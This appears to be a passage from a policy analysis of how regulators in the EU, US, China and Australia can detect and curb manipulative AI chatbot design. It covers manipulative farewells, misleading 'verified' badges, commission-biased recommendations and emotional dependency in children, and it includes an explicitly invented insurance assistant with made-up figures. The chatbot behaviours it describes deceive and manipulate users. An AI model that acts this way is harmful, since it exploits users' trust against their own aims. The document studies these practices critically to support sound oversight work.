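She also worries that a company could cite the switch to defend a feature that is manipulative under the general ban. The final text should explicitly rule out that defence, because a user who has not noticed the manipulation has no reason to look for the switch.

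On the other side, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers the category itself unsound. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could describe books or television. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it does not undermine a narrower rule against designs that keep people longer than they said they wanted to stay, because an experiment can measure that without diagnosing anyone. "Excessive" would also be easier to enforce if the law tied it to users' own aims.

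### Agents that buy things

The proposal also covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. On first use, she would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases (such as those above a set price), or none. If the software's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, Article 26(4)(b) would require the software to disclose this and get her confirmation, whatever setting she had chosen.

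The law firm William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification" in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). It is narrower than the duty that Balkin or Richards and Hartzog proposed, but much easier to check. An investigator could set an AI travel agent to buy without confirmation, request a hotel a few hundred times, and count how often it booked a commission-paying hotel without first asking for approval.

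Disclosure may not change many decisions. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a promoted book. A separate confirmation might work better than a label because it interrupts the purchase. But a user who has already confirmed thirty good bookings could easily approve the next one without reading it.

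Article 26 would not cover an assistant that can recommend a hotel but not book it, so a regulator would have to rely on the general rules against misleading omissions. Financial services are also outside Article 26, although a commission on a loan could cost someone far more than a commission on a hotel. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, quotes the campaign group Finance Watch criticising the draft's dark-pattern rules for lacking ambition in financial services.

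Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, supports the rules on agents and on free trials. Under the free-trial rule, a trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly agreed at the end. But he points out that a company could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the trial. An assistant could make that offer in a single sentence, so the loophole would be easy to exploit.

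### Fines and timing

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain infringements that affect many EU countries. For coordinated cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had an annual turnover of €10 billion worldwide and €500 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while the maximum fine from a national authority could be as low as €20 million.

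That difference explains much of the interest in central enforcement. The consumer group Euroconsumers told AFP that strong rules matter only if authorities enforce them properly. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* also supports giving the Commission more power to make companies comply.

None of this is law yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, and Busch and colleagues cite a timetable that would make them fully binding by 2030 at the latest. For now, an auditor should apply the 2005 directive and use the proposal only as a guide to what companies may soon have to change.

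### Two Italian cases

Regulators have found it easier to act on grounds that do not depend on a theory of manipulation. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was concerned about children receiving unsuitable replies, and that the app, which was meant to improve people's moods, posed risks to emotionally fragile users. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

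The grounds for the fine were narrower than those concerns. The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing people's data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no effective way to keep children out, although it claimed to exclude them. An investigator could find most of this by reading the policy and trying to register as a child. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika's expressions of affection manipulated anyone. Luka could correct all of these faults without changing how the chatbot said goodbye.

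Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in June 2025. It alleged that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly and prominently enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It argued that this was a misleading omission because people unaware of the risk might use the service, or rely on its answers, when they otherwise would not. The authority did not need to show that DeepSeek intended to mislead anyone.

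In January 2026, the authority announced that it had closed the case without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more immediate warnings, including in Italian. The warnings should help people who had assumed that the chatbot was always right, but a warning beside every answer doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

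## Choosing between disclosure, bans and design duties

The warnings that DeepSeek promised are a mild remedy because they inform users without changing the chatbot. Regulators can go further by banning a particular feature or by imposing a design duty, which requires a company to prevent a certain kind of harm but lets it decide how. Warnings are the easiest of the three to check, and design duties are the hardest.

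| Type of rule | Example | What an investigator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that the chatbot is not human | Whether the notice appears when it should |
| Ban on a feature | Do not obstruct a user who wants to leave | How often the forbidden reply appears |
| Design duty | Do not make children emotionally dependent | What the product does to its users over months |

### Notices that a chatbot is not human

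Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that users know by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with AI. Companies can leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find this obvious.

New York and California both require notices telling users that a companion chatbot is not human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the conversation continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Users the company knows are minors must always get the notice and, at least every three hours, a reminder to take a break. Both laws also require a procedure for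 responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July.

A notice that a chatbot is a machine can have a large effect on people who don't already know. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed at the start that it was a machine. Customers who got the notice thought the same chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They were entitled to know it was a machine, but the notice lowered their trust even though it contained no information about the quality of the offer.

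Notices seem to do much less to reduce persuasion by text. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, but labelling a message as AI-written made no significant difference to how far it moved them. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery, participants who thought the adviser was an AI trusted it less but were still swayed.

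Someone who downloads a companion app already knows that it is software, so a notice tells her nothing new. The three-hour reminder also comes too late for much of what happens in these apps. The curiosity hook described earlier added about 82 seconds to conversations of around 15 minutes, so a user could encounter it every evening without seeing a second notice. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated reminders could even deepen the distress of isolated people. Their warning is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to test reminders before requiring them more often.

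Disclosing a financial interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company that had to label its commissions might similarly test sales pitches until one sold as well with the label as without it.

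Disclosure works best when it tells people something they don't know in time for them to act on it. For example, the notice "This company keeps what you type here" could be useful just before someone describes a medical problem to an AI therapist character. If people already know what is happening and the design still influences them, a regulator has to require a change to the design.

### Banning a feature

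In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed banning companies that offer emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. Under its draft rules on human-like AI services, a company would have to stop the service promptly when someone asked to quit by pressing a button or typing certain words. It would also have to show a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia*, China's rules of July 2026 take an approach to emotional dependence comparable to Australia's.

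An exit rule has good experimental support. All five of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people in the conversation, and a company could use a plain goodbye instead. The rule is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can say goodbye to the chatbot a few hundred times and count the replies that try to stop the user from leaving, without having to prove harm or define manipulation.

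A ban this simple needs an exception. A user who types "goodbye" after describing suicidal thoughts may be in danger, and the chatbot should ask whether she is safe. The exception could cover replies that respond to a sign of danger and offer help from a person. Investigators would have to read some replies in context, but a line about how much the chatbot will miss her would still break the ban.

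The more serious weakness of banning specific features is that a company can comply fully and get the same effect another way. If it can't delay a user's goodbye, it can send a notification ten minutes later. The main argument for a broader design duty is that a list of banned features covers only what companies have already tried.

### Design duties in Europe and Australia

The EU still has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May for the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would begin to fill this gap. Its Article 14 covers chatbots, and the proposal would also restrict children under 15 from opening accounts on certain social networks and video platforms by themselves.

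Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 applies to both companion and general chatbots if minors can use them. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", assess the risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards. Narrower bans would stop social networks, video platforms and games from switching on a built-in chatbot automatically, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it.

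Covering both companion chatbots and general assistants makes sense. JCOTS concluded that separating "AI companions" from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because people turn to general assistants for company too, and the risks come from the underlying models and features. Companies could also easily avoid a law limited to products sold as companions by selling the same product as an assistant.

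The duty is narrower than it sounds in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, where the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. As Roeingh reads the text, it bans neither companionship nor emotional engagement, so a company has to work out where attachment turns into dependency. A teenager who finds comfort in a chatbot after a bad day may be fine, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

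Roeingh gives three signs that regular use is turning into reliance: the chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. Parliament and the Council could add these to the Act as examples. Investigators would then have specific behaviors to look for, and the general duty would still cover designs that nobody has thought of yet.

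Roeingh also objects that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce agreeable and affectionate behaviour. This gap seems less serious because the duty covers how the system behaves. A company whose model pleaded with children would have to fix it, by retraining if instructions were not enough. The gap would hamper the regulator only if companies could leave the reward criteria out of their risk assessments.

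A bigger problem is that micro and small companies would be exempt from monitoring after launch. In EU law, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A team that small can run a companion app with many users. If dependency takes months to develop, monitoring is the duty most likely to reveal it, so it would be better to base the exemption on the number of children who use the product.

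Article 14 would also overlap with the Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors on online platforms. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, expected the Digital Fairness Act to address many of the same designs. A private companion app may not count as an online platform, so the overlap there is mostly with the Digital Fairness Act. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on both proposals, so they have time to make them consistent.

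Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The Act sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the Act also requires companies to carry out annual risk assessments that consider "addictive tools" and lets individuals sue for damages.

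In October the House of Representatives added an amendment by Kate Chaney, an independent member. Mills reports that it covers chatbot behaviour that imitates emotional closeness and leads a child to depend on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". The Senate made further changes before the bill passed, so the wording in the final Act may differ. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, the amendment would not stop children from using chatbots.

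The phrase "in place of human relationships" is useful because it describes something researchers can measure, such as whether children see their friends less often, whereas "emotional dependencies" in the European text could include a harmless fondness. But the first phrase could miss a child who had no friends to begin with and became very dependent on a chatbot. The opposition complained that the Act as a whole rests on "undefined concepts of harm", and its leader has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election.

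Neither Article 14 nor Chaney's amendment protects adults. There are good reasons to start with children, but most of the experimental evidence comes from adults, including all the farewell experiments, and JCOTS found documented emotional harm in both children and adults. JCOTS also found little evidence that particular features cause such harm across the population, but it recommended legislation anyway, partly to make companies disclose the information researchers need. That is a reasonable basis for transparency rules and for acting against the most extreme harms, but a weaker one for restricting a feature that may also protect people, such as memory.

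### What a chatbot should remember about a child

Article 14 would by default bar a chatbot from reusing what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. Memory makes an artificial relationship feel continuous. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of people. According to the proposal's preamble, a chatbot with lasting memory also accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns.

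But suppose the child says one evening that he wants to die, and the next day types only that he is tired. A chatbot without memory may suggest an early night, while one that remembers could ask how he is feeling and direct him to someone who can help.

The safety exception is meant for this case, but its value will depend on how companies interpret it. A company could keep almost everything a child says by arguing that it is relevant to his mood. A very cautious company might keep nothing and miss the warning. One solution is to store safety information separately. For a limited time after a disclosure like this one, the chatbot would receive a short note that the user had mentioned suicide, with instructions for responding if he seemed distressed. It would not receive his favourite song or the name of the friend he had argued with.

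An investigator can test such a system with invented users. On the first day, half mention suicidal thoughts and half mention a hobby. The next day, they all send the same ambiguous message. The chatbot should check more often on the users who mentioned suicidal thoughts. If it asks every user about suicide, its memory adds nothing. It also should not bring up the hobby, because that would show that the company is keeping more than the exception allows.

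### Testing for dependency that takes months

Simulated conversations can reveal whether a chatbot pleads or claims to be irreplaceable, but not whether its users lose touch with friends. A provider has to follow real people over time to find that out. Mills notes that no standard method exists for testing whether a chatbot fosters dependence.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have used it more. A provider has to randomise a feature to find out whether it causes dependency.

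A provider could test whether a feature makes children dependent by gradually withdrawing it from a randomly chosen half of those who already have it. Giving children a new feature to see whether they become dependent on it would be harder to justify. Each month, the provider would ask children in both groups how often they see friends, whom they would turn to after a bad day, and whether they have tried to cut down and failed. Usage logs can show late-night sessions but not the rest of a child's life, so the surveys are needed. They also have to include children who stop using the app, since those who remain may be the most attached.

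Such a trial needs many participants because serious dependency is probably uncommon. If 4% of users became dependent over six months with the feature and 2% without it, the provider would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 30% stopped answering the surveys, the provider would have to start with about 1,600 in each group.

No company will wait six months before every release, but a company could check for Roeingh's three signs in simulated conversations before launch, release the feature to a limited group, and continue the trial after that. It should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the feature, because the feature may be earning money by the time the results arrive.

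### A watchdog beside the chat

Regulators could also support tools that help people resist manipulation as it happens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one called AI Watchdog, which monitors a user's conversation with a chatbot. An animated dog sits beside the chat and barks when a second AI model classifies a message as a dark pattern. The program names the suspected pattern and asks the user a question about the exchange, without telling them what to do. Because it is separate from the chatbot, someone other than the chatbot's maker can run it.

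In the experiment described earlier, where people planned a trip and a work presentation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 30. They planned dark patterns for 10 of the chatbot's 28 messages, and participants made a choice after each of those 10.

| Help | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% |
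| A warning during the chat, which the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same warning, but the user had to write a reply | 63.0% |

Of the four kinds of help, only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount compared with no help. The reduction was 18 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28. The researchers had expected the required reply to work best, and it didn't. However, the differences among the four kinds of help are small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a warning works better than a briefing or that having to write a reply makes the warning less effective.

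The averages are hard to interpret because following a steered suggestion is not always a mistake. The clearest evidence comes from a choice in which the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning.

False alarms could make the tool less useful in everyday conversations. Based on the published error counts for the group with dismissable warnings, the dog barked at about 87% of the planned dark patterns and about 23% of the other messages. A bark was therefore almost four times as likely for a planned dark pattern as for another message, which made it useful evidence in a conversation where more than a third of the messages were meant to manipulate. If only one message in 50 were manipulative, about 93% of the barks would be false alarms.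 Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, so many users would probably learn to ignore the dog.

The tool also raises privacy concerns because it has to read everything the user types. The researchers ran its model, Llama-3.3-70B, on their own server. They chose an open-weight model so that a smaller one could eventually run on the user's device, but most phones and laptops could not run this one. A regulator who wanted to encourage such tools could require chatbot companies to give the tools access when a user requests it, and could publish the tools' error rates.

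### Making people think before they accept an answer

The required reply in the experiment is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they can accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or click to ask for it. People were less likely to follow wrong advice with these measures than with explanations alone, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would remove the protection, which is an argument for requiring it where mistakes are serious.

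Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forms of it failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Teaching people to recognise manipulation tactics also has limits. In five studies with 7,286 participants, training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but they became better at telling true claims from false ones only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

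Cognitive forcing seems best suited to a single important decision. Before recommending a hotel, a travel assistant could ask which one the user would pick from a plain list. Asking for a written reply every few messages in a long conversation would irritate people, and many would type anything to dismiss the prompt.

### Checking that a remedy worked

A company can comply with an order by removing a manipulative feature and still leave users no better off. Repeating the measurement that revealed the problem can show whether the change helped, if the test uses the same goodbye messages, the same definition of a manipulative reply and a similar mix of users. The people who classify the replies should not know which version of the chatbot produced them. If none of 200 replies is manipulative, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

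It is best to keep a small group on a plain version throughout. Usage rises in winter and falls when a rival launches a new app, so anyone comparing usage before and after the remedy could credit it with a change that would have happened anyway. Comparing other users with the plain-version group also shows how much of the original effect is left.

The second half of the check is to see whether the same effect returns through another feature. For example, the company described earlier, whose users wanted to stop by ten o'clock, could remove its curiosity hook and then, a month later, start sending notifications such as "I just thought of something".

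| Per 1,000 users | With the hook | After the remedy | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept talking past ten | 400 | 160 | 150 |
| Reopened the app after ten because of a notification | 40 | 230 | 40 |
| Used the app past ten for either reason | 430 | 370 | 180 |

An auditor who repeated only the first measurement would conclude that the remedy had almost completely worked, since just 10 more people per 1,000 kept talking than with the plain version. But people's evenings have hardly changed. With the hook, 250 more people per 1,000 used the app past ten than with the plain version, and after the remedy the figure is still 190. (Some people did both, so the rows don't add up.)

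The most important measure is therefore the one closest to what users wanted, which here was to stop by ten. An order should name that outcome as well as the banned feature, and give the regulator access to the results of later A/B tests, where a replacement for the feature is likely to appear first. Australia's annual risk assessments are a natural time to repeat the check, but a chatbot can change more than once a year. A new model may produce pleading messages again even if the instructions stay the same, so the company should rerun the test of 200 goodbyes each time it changes the model.

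## Judging one assistant by every test

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. To see where that happens, consider Fennel, a health-insurance assistant that does not exist. All the figures about it are invented too. Fennel helps people in the United States and in one EU country to understand and buy health cover. When an auditor asks it 1,000 questions with known answers, it gets 850 right. It has five features:

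- Every answer has a green "verified" badge. The software behind the badge checks only that the answer contains a link.
- Every answer cites a web page, which usually supports the text.
- The assistant is called Ruth, writes warmly and remembers earlier conversations. A line on every screen identifies Ruth as an AI.
- Ruth presents one plan as "your best match", and the company earns a commission if the user buys it. Only the terms of use mention commissions.
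- When a user says goodbye, Ruth usually replies that there is something she should know about her cover before she goes.

| Feature | Tracks reliability? | Changes decisions against users' aims? | Whose interests? | Deceptive or unfair in US law? | Manipulative or unfair in EU law? | Specific rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | No | Yes, users accept more wrong answers | Company's | Deceptive | Misleading | None that clearly applies |
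| Citations | Partly | No, they help a little | Both | No | No, though a single wrong answer may be | None |
| Ruth's persona and memory | No | Yes, users disclose more | Mostly company's | Probably neither | Uncertain | AI notice; consent to store health data |
| Recommended plan | The facts do, the ranking doesn't | Yes, users pay more | Company's | Deceptive, probably unfair | Misleading | Insurance rules on conflicts of interest |
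| Delayed goodbye | Rarely | Yes, users buy when they meant only to ask | Company's | Deceptive when there is nothing to tell | Probably manipulative | EU rule on selling financial services online |

The US column applies the FTC's tests, but the FTC might not be the agency that brings the case. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance mostly to the states and limits the FTC's authority where a state already regulates the conduct. State insurance departments enforce their own bans on deceptive and unfair practices, using similar tests.

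### The badge

The badge appears on all 850 right answers and all 150 wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In a randomised experiment, people who saw no badge accepted 80% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, a gap of 35 points. Those who saw it accepted 92% and 74%, a gap of 18 points. If the assistant wrongly tells someone that her plan covers a hip operation, she is much more likely to rely on that answer when it carries the badge.

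The case for deception under US law is easy to make. In a survey, 46% of people who saw the badge thought someone or something had checked the answer's claims, compared with 9% of people who saw a plain dot. The 37-point difference is far above the 10% to 15% that a court found sufficient in the Firestone case.

A European regulator could cite a recent decision against X. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports the Commission's finding that X's blue tick deceived users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without meaningful verification. The fine also covered failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it doesn't show how large a fine for a misleading badge alone would be. The rule X broke with its blue tick applies only to online platforms, which Fennel is not. The regulator would have to bring a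 case against Fennel for a misleading practice under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, but could use the same reasoning about what "verified" means. The directive's blacklist also bans displaying a trust mark without authorisation, though a company's own badge probably doesn't count as one.

### The citations

Every answer has a citation, so a user learns something from it only if she opens it. The cited page supports 765 of the 850 right answers (90%). It also supports 60 of the 150 wrong ones (40%), often because it describes last year's plan. The ratio of these two rates is 2.25. If the page supports the answer, she can be 93% confident that the answer is right. If it doesn't, she should be only 49% confident, and it would be sensible to phone the insurer.

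Users open only 8% of the links, so few users benefit from them. The citations do no harm, though, because the acceptance gap is 35 points with them and 30 without.

An engineer would want to fix citations that fail to support 175 answers in 1,000, but a regulator would have little legal reason to act unless the company had advertised something better, such as "Every answer backed by your plan documents," which would be false. In the EU, a single wrong answer about someone's cover, with or without a citation, could still be a misleading practice, as in the case of the Hungarian cable company.

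### Ruth

Ruth's name and manner are the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so they fail the reliability test. To measure their effect on decisions, the auditor follows the protocol described earlier. She asks 2,000 people which health topics they would rather not discuss with a company that sells insurance, then assigns half to Ruth and half to a plain assistant with the same facts. In the plain group, 12% disclose something from their own list, compared with 27% in Ruth's group. A week later, 5% of the plain group and 14% of Ruth's group regret what they disclosed.

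In a survey, however, 96% of users knew that Ruth is software and that the company behind it sells insurance. The persona therefore passes the deception test easily, even though it fails the test of effect. A regulator who used only the deception test would approve the feature that gets people to reveal their diagnoses.

The unfairness test doesn't help much either, because regret about a disclosure is a subjective harm. The case would be stronger if the company used what people said to sell them more expensive cover. Its launch records suggest that it hoped to, since it tested two personas and chose Ruth because users disclosed more, which made offers easier to tailor. On Klenk's indifference view, this is manipulation. On the hidden-influence account, the answer depends on whether users could easily have found out why Ruth asked so many questions. Users do benefit from the memory, since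 they don't have to list their prescriptions again.

The line on the screen satisfies the EU AI Act's notice requirement. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's other obligations for ordinary chatbots as minimal. EU data protection law usually requires explicit consent to store health information, and a button marked "Remember our chats" may not be specific enough. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban traders from targeting advertisements using profiles based on health data. That would stop Ruth from using a remembered diagnosis to promote a plan, if a paid recommendation counts as an advertisement.

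Another rule probably doesn't apply to Fennel, though it seems to fit. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) lets consumers who get explanations of a financial service from a chatbot ask for a person instead, free of charge and during business hours. The preamble makes an exception where other EU legislation has its own rules on explanations, and names the Insurance Distribution Directive as an example. A bank's customers may therefore have a right to speak to a person that Fennel's customers lack.

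### The recommended plan

The auditor invents 500 customers with different needs and asks Ruth to recommend a plan for each. With the real commissions, Ruth recommends the cheapest suitable plan to 310 of them (62%). When the company makes all the commissions equal and changes nothing else, the figure rises to 460 (92%). Everything Ruth says about the plans is accurate in both runs, and the badges and citations look the same, so checking these would not reveal that the commissions make some of Ruth's recommendations disloyal.

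In an experiment with real buyers, 29% of those who saw the commission-based ranking bought a plan even though an equally good one was cheaper, compared with 11% of those who saw a neutral ranking. The cheaper plan cost an average of $22 a month less, or $264 a year. If 30,000 people buy through Fennel each year, the ranking causes about 5,400 of them to overpay, by a total of about $1.4 million.

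Most people would take "your best match" to mean that the company had ranked the plans by how well they fit the customer's needs. The recommendation is therefore likely to be deceptive under US law and misleading under EU law, and the note about commissions in the terms of use is too obscure to correct that impression. The recommendation is probably also unfair under the US test, for the same reasons as the travel assistant's hotel ranking.

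An EU regulator may not need any of these arguments. The Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016 requires sellers to act in their customers' best interests. It also forbids pay arrangements that could give a seller an incentive to recommend one product when another it offers would suit the customer better. For insurance, the EU already has something close to the duty of loyalty that Balkin proposed for online companies. US federal rules similarly forbid brokers' websites that sell plans through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces from basing recommendations on what insurers pay. A regulator with a specific rule like this only has to show how the company gets paid and how that affects the ranking.

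### The delayed goodbye

The auditor says goodbye to Ruth 200 times and gets the delaying message 164 times. In 41 of those conversations, Ruth then mentions something useful, such as an enrolment deadline. In the other 123, Ruth repeats something the user has already read.

The companion-app experiments by De Freitas and colleagues measured how much longer people stayed. For an insurance assistant, measuring what people buy is more useful. Among 1,000 people who said beforehand that they only wanted information that day, 40 bought a plan after a plain goodbye. Among another 1,000 who got the delaying message, 95 did. A week later, 12 people in the plain-goodbye group and 48 in the delaying-message group regretted buying. The message therefore caused 55 extra purchases, and regretted purchases rose by 36.

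In the US, Ruth's promise of something the user "should know" is deceptive in the 123 conversations where Ruth has nothing new to tell. The 41 useful messages are not deceptive, and banning them could leave someone without cover. The same sentence can therefore pass or fail the tests depending on what follows it.

EU law has a more specific rule in Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 16e Additional protection regarding online interfaces* (2023). It bars traders from using their interfaces to deceive or manipulate consumers when concluding distance contracts for financial services, including insurance, and has applied since 19 June 2026. The directive's preamble describes dark patterns as distorting choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator could rely on the extra purchases without finding out why the company wrote the message.

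The company could argue that a user who says goodbye is not concluding a contract, but this would be a weak defence because 55 people went on to conclude one. The details also vary between countries, as national law has to address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking people to reconsider, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. A country that chose only the last would have no specific ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider, though the general ban would still apply. Countries may go further, because the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* allows stricter national rules for financial services.

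Buyers who regret a policy can usually withdraw within 14 days. That reduces the harm, but someone who never learns about a cheaper plan has no reason to withdraw.

### A version that earns its trust

The redesigned Fennel keeps all five features but changes what each one depends on.

| Feature | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | On every answer; acceptance gap of 18 points | Only when the current plan document supports the answer; gap of 46 points |
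| Citations | Link to a page that supports 82.5% of answers | Quote the relevant passage, or state that Ruth found none |
| Ruth | 27% disclose something they had wanted to keep private | Same name and tone, but asks only for details that affect the comparison, and users choose what it stores; 14% disclose |
| Recommended plan | 62% get the cheapest suitable plan | Ranking ignores commissions, and the fee appears beside the plan; 92% |
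| Goodbye | Delays 82% of users | Plain goodbye, plus a reminder if a deadline falls within two weeks |

The new badge appears on 680 of the 850 right answers (80%) and 15 of the 150 wrong ones (10%), a ratio of 8. Answers with a badge are right 98% of the time, and answers without one are right 56% of the time. Users now accept 83% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones.

Users therefore accept only 761 answers in 1,000, down from 893. They accept about 55 fewer wrong answers, but also about 76 fewer right ones. The trade is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times as bad as doubting a right one. That is surely true for health cover, because acting on a wrong answer may leave someone with a hospital bill, while doubting a right one leads to a phone call.

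The new recommendation still involves a conflict of interest. Even if every insurer pays the same fee, the company earns nothing when it tells a customer that the cover she gets from her employer is good enough. The auditor's invented customers should therefore include some who don't need to buy anything.

### Who has to prove it

The company has most of the evidence about Fennel, including the persona tests and the commission contracts, but the regulator usually has to prove that a design is unlawful. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that making regulators establish unfairness case by case has done little to stop deceptive design. BEUC wants businesses to have to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. A proposal published by the DSA Observatory goes further and would require traders to show that their designs do not exploit consumers' vulnerability or the imbalance between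 traders and consumers.

Industry groups object that this would make companies too cautious. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, warns of "defensive over-compliance". In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), a lawyer for the German online retailers' association complains that traders will have to prove they did not know an advertising audience included vulnerable customers. This may overstate the burden. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the relevant bans in the proposal apply only where a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or, for personalised prices, vulnerable, and traders need not collect extra data to find out.

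The wider objection is partly right, because no company can show that a design never exploits anyone, and a small one can't afford a trial for every change to its chatbot's tone. But companies can still bear some of the burden of proof. US advertisers already need evidence for a factual claim before they make it, and EU courts can require traders to provide evidence for theirs. Fennel's company should therefore have to explain what "verified" means, even if the regulator hasn't run an experiment.

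For designs that make no factual claim, a reasonable compromise is to require the regulator to show an easily obtained warning sign before the burden of proof shifts to the company. If 123 of 164 delayed goodbyes lead to nothing new, the company should have to hand over its tests and show that users are no worse off. If the regulator only suspects that Ruth is too friendly, the company should not have to prove anything yet.

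### False alarms and misses

How much evidence to require also depends on how harmful mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 features, of which 100 are manipulative. A cheap screening test flags 90 of the 100, but also 180 of the 900 harmless features, so only a third of the 270 flagged features are manipulative. The regulator could then require a randomised experiment on all 270, which would confirm 72 of the manipulative features and misclassify 9 harmless ones as manipulative.

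| When the regulator acts | Manipulative features missed | Harmless features restricted |
|---|---|---|
| After the cheap test | 10 | 180 |
| After both tests | 28 | 9 |

Waiting for the experiments avoids 171 false alarms about harmless features but adds 18 misses. Leaving aside the resources the experiments require, waiting is the better policy unless a miss does more than 9.5 times as much damage as a false alarm. A miss might do that much damage when a chatbot discourages people from seeking medical help, but is unlikely to in the case of Ruth's friendly greeting.

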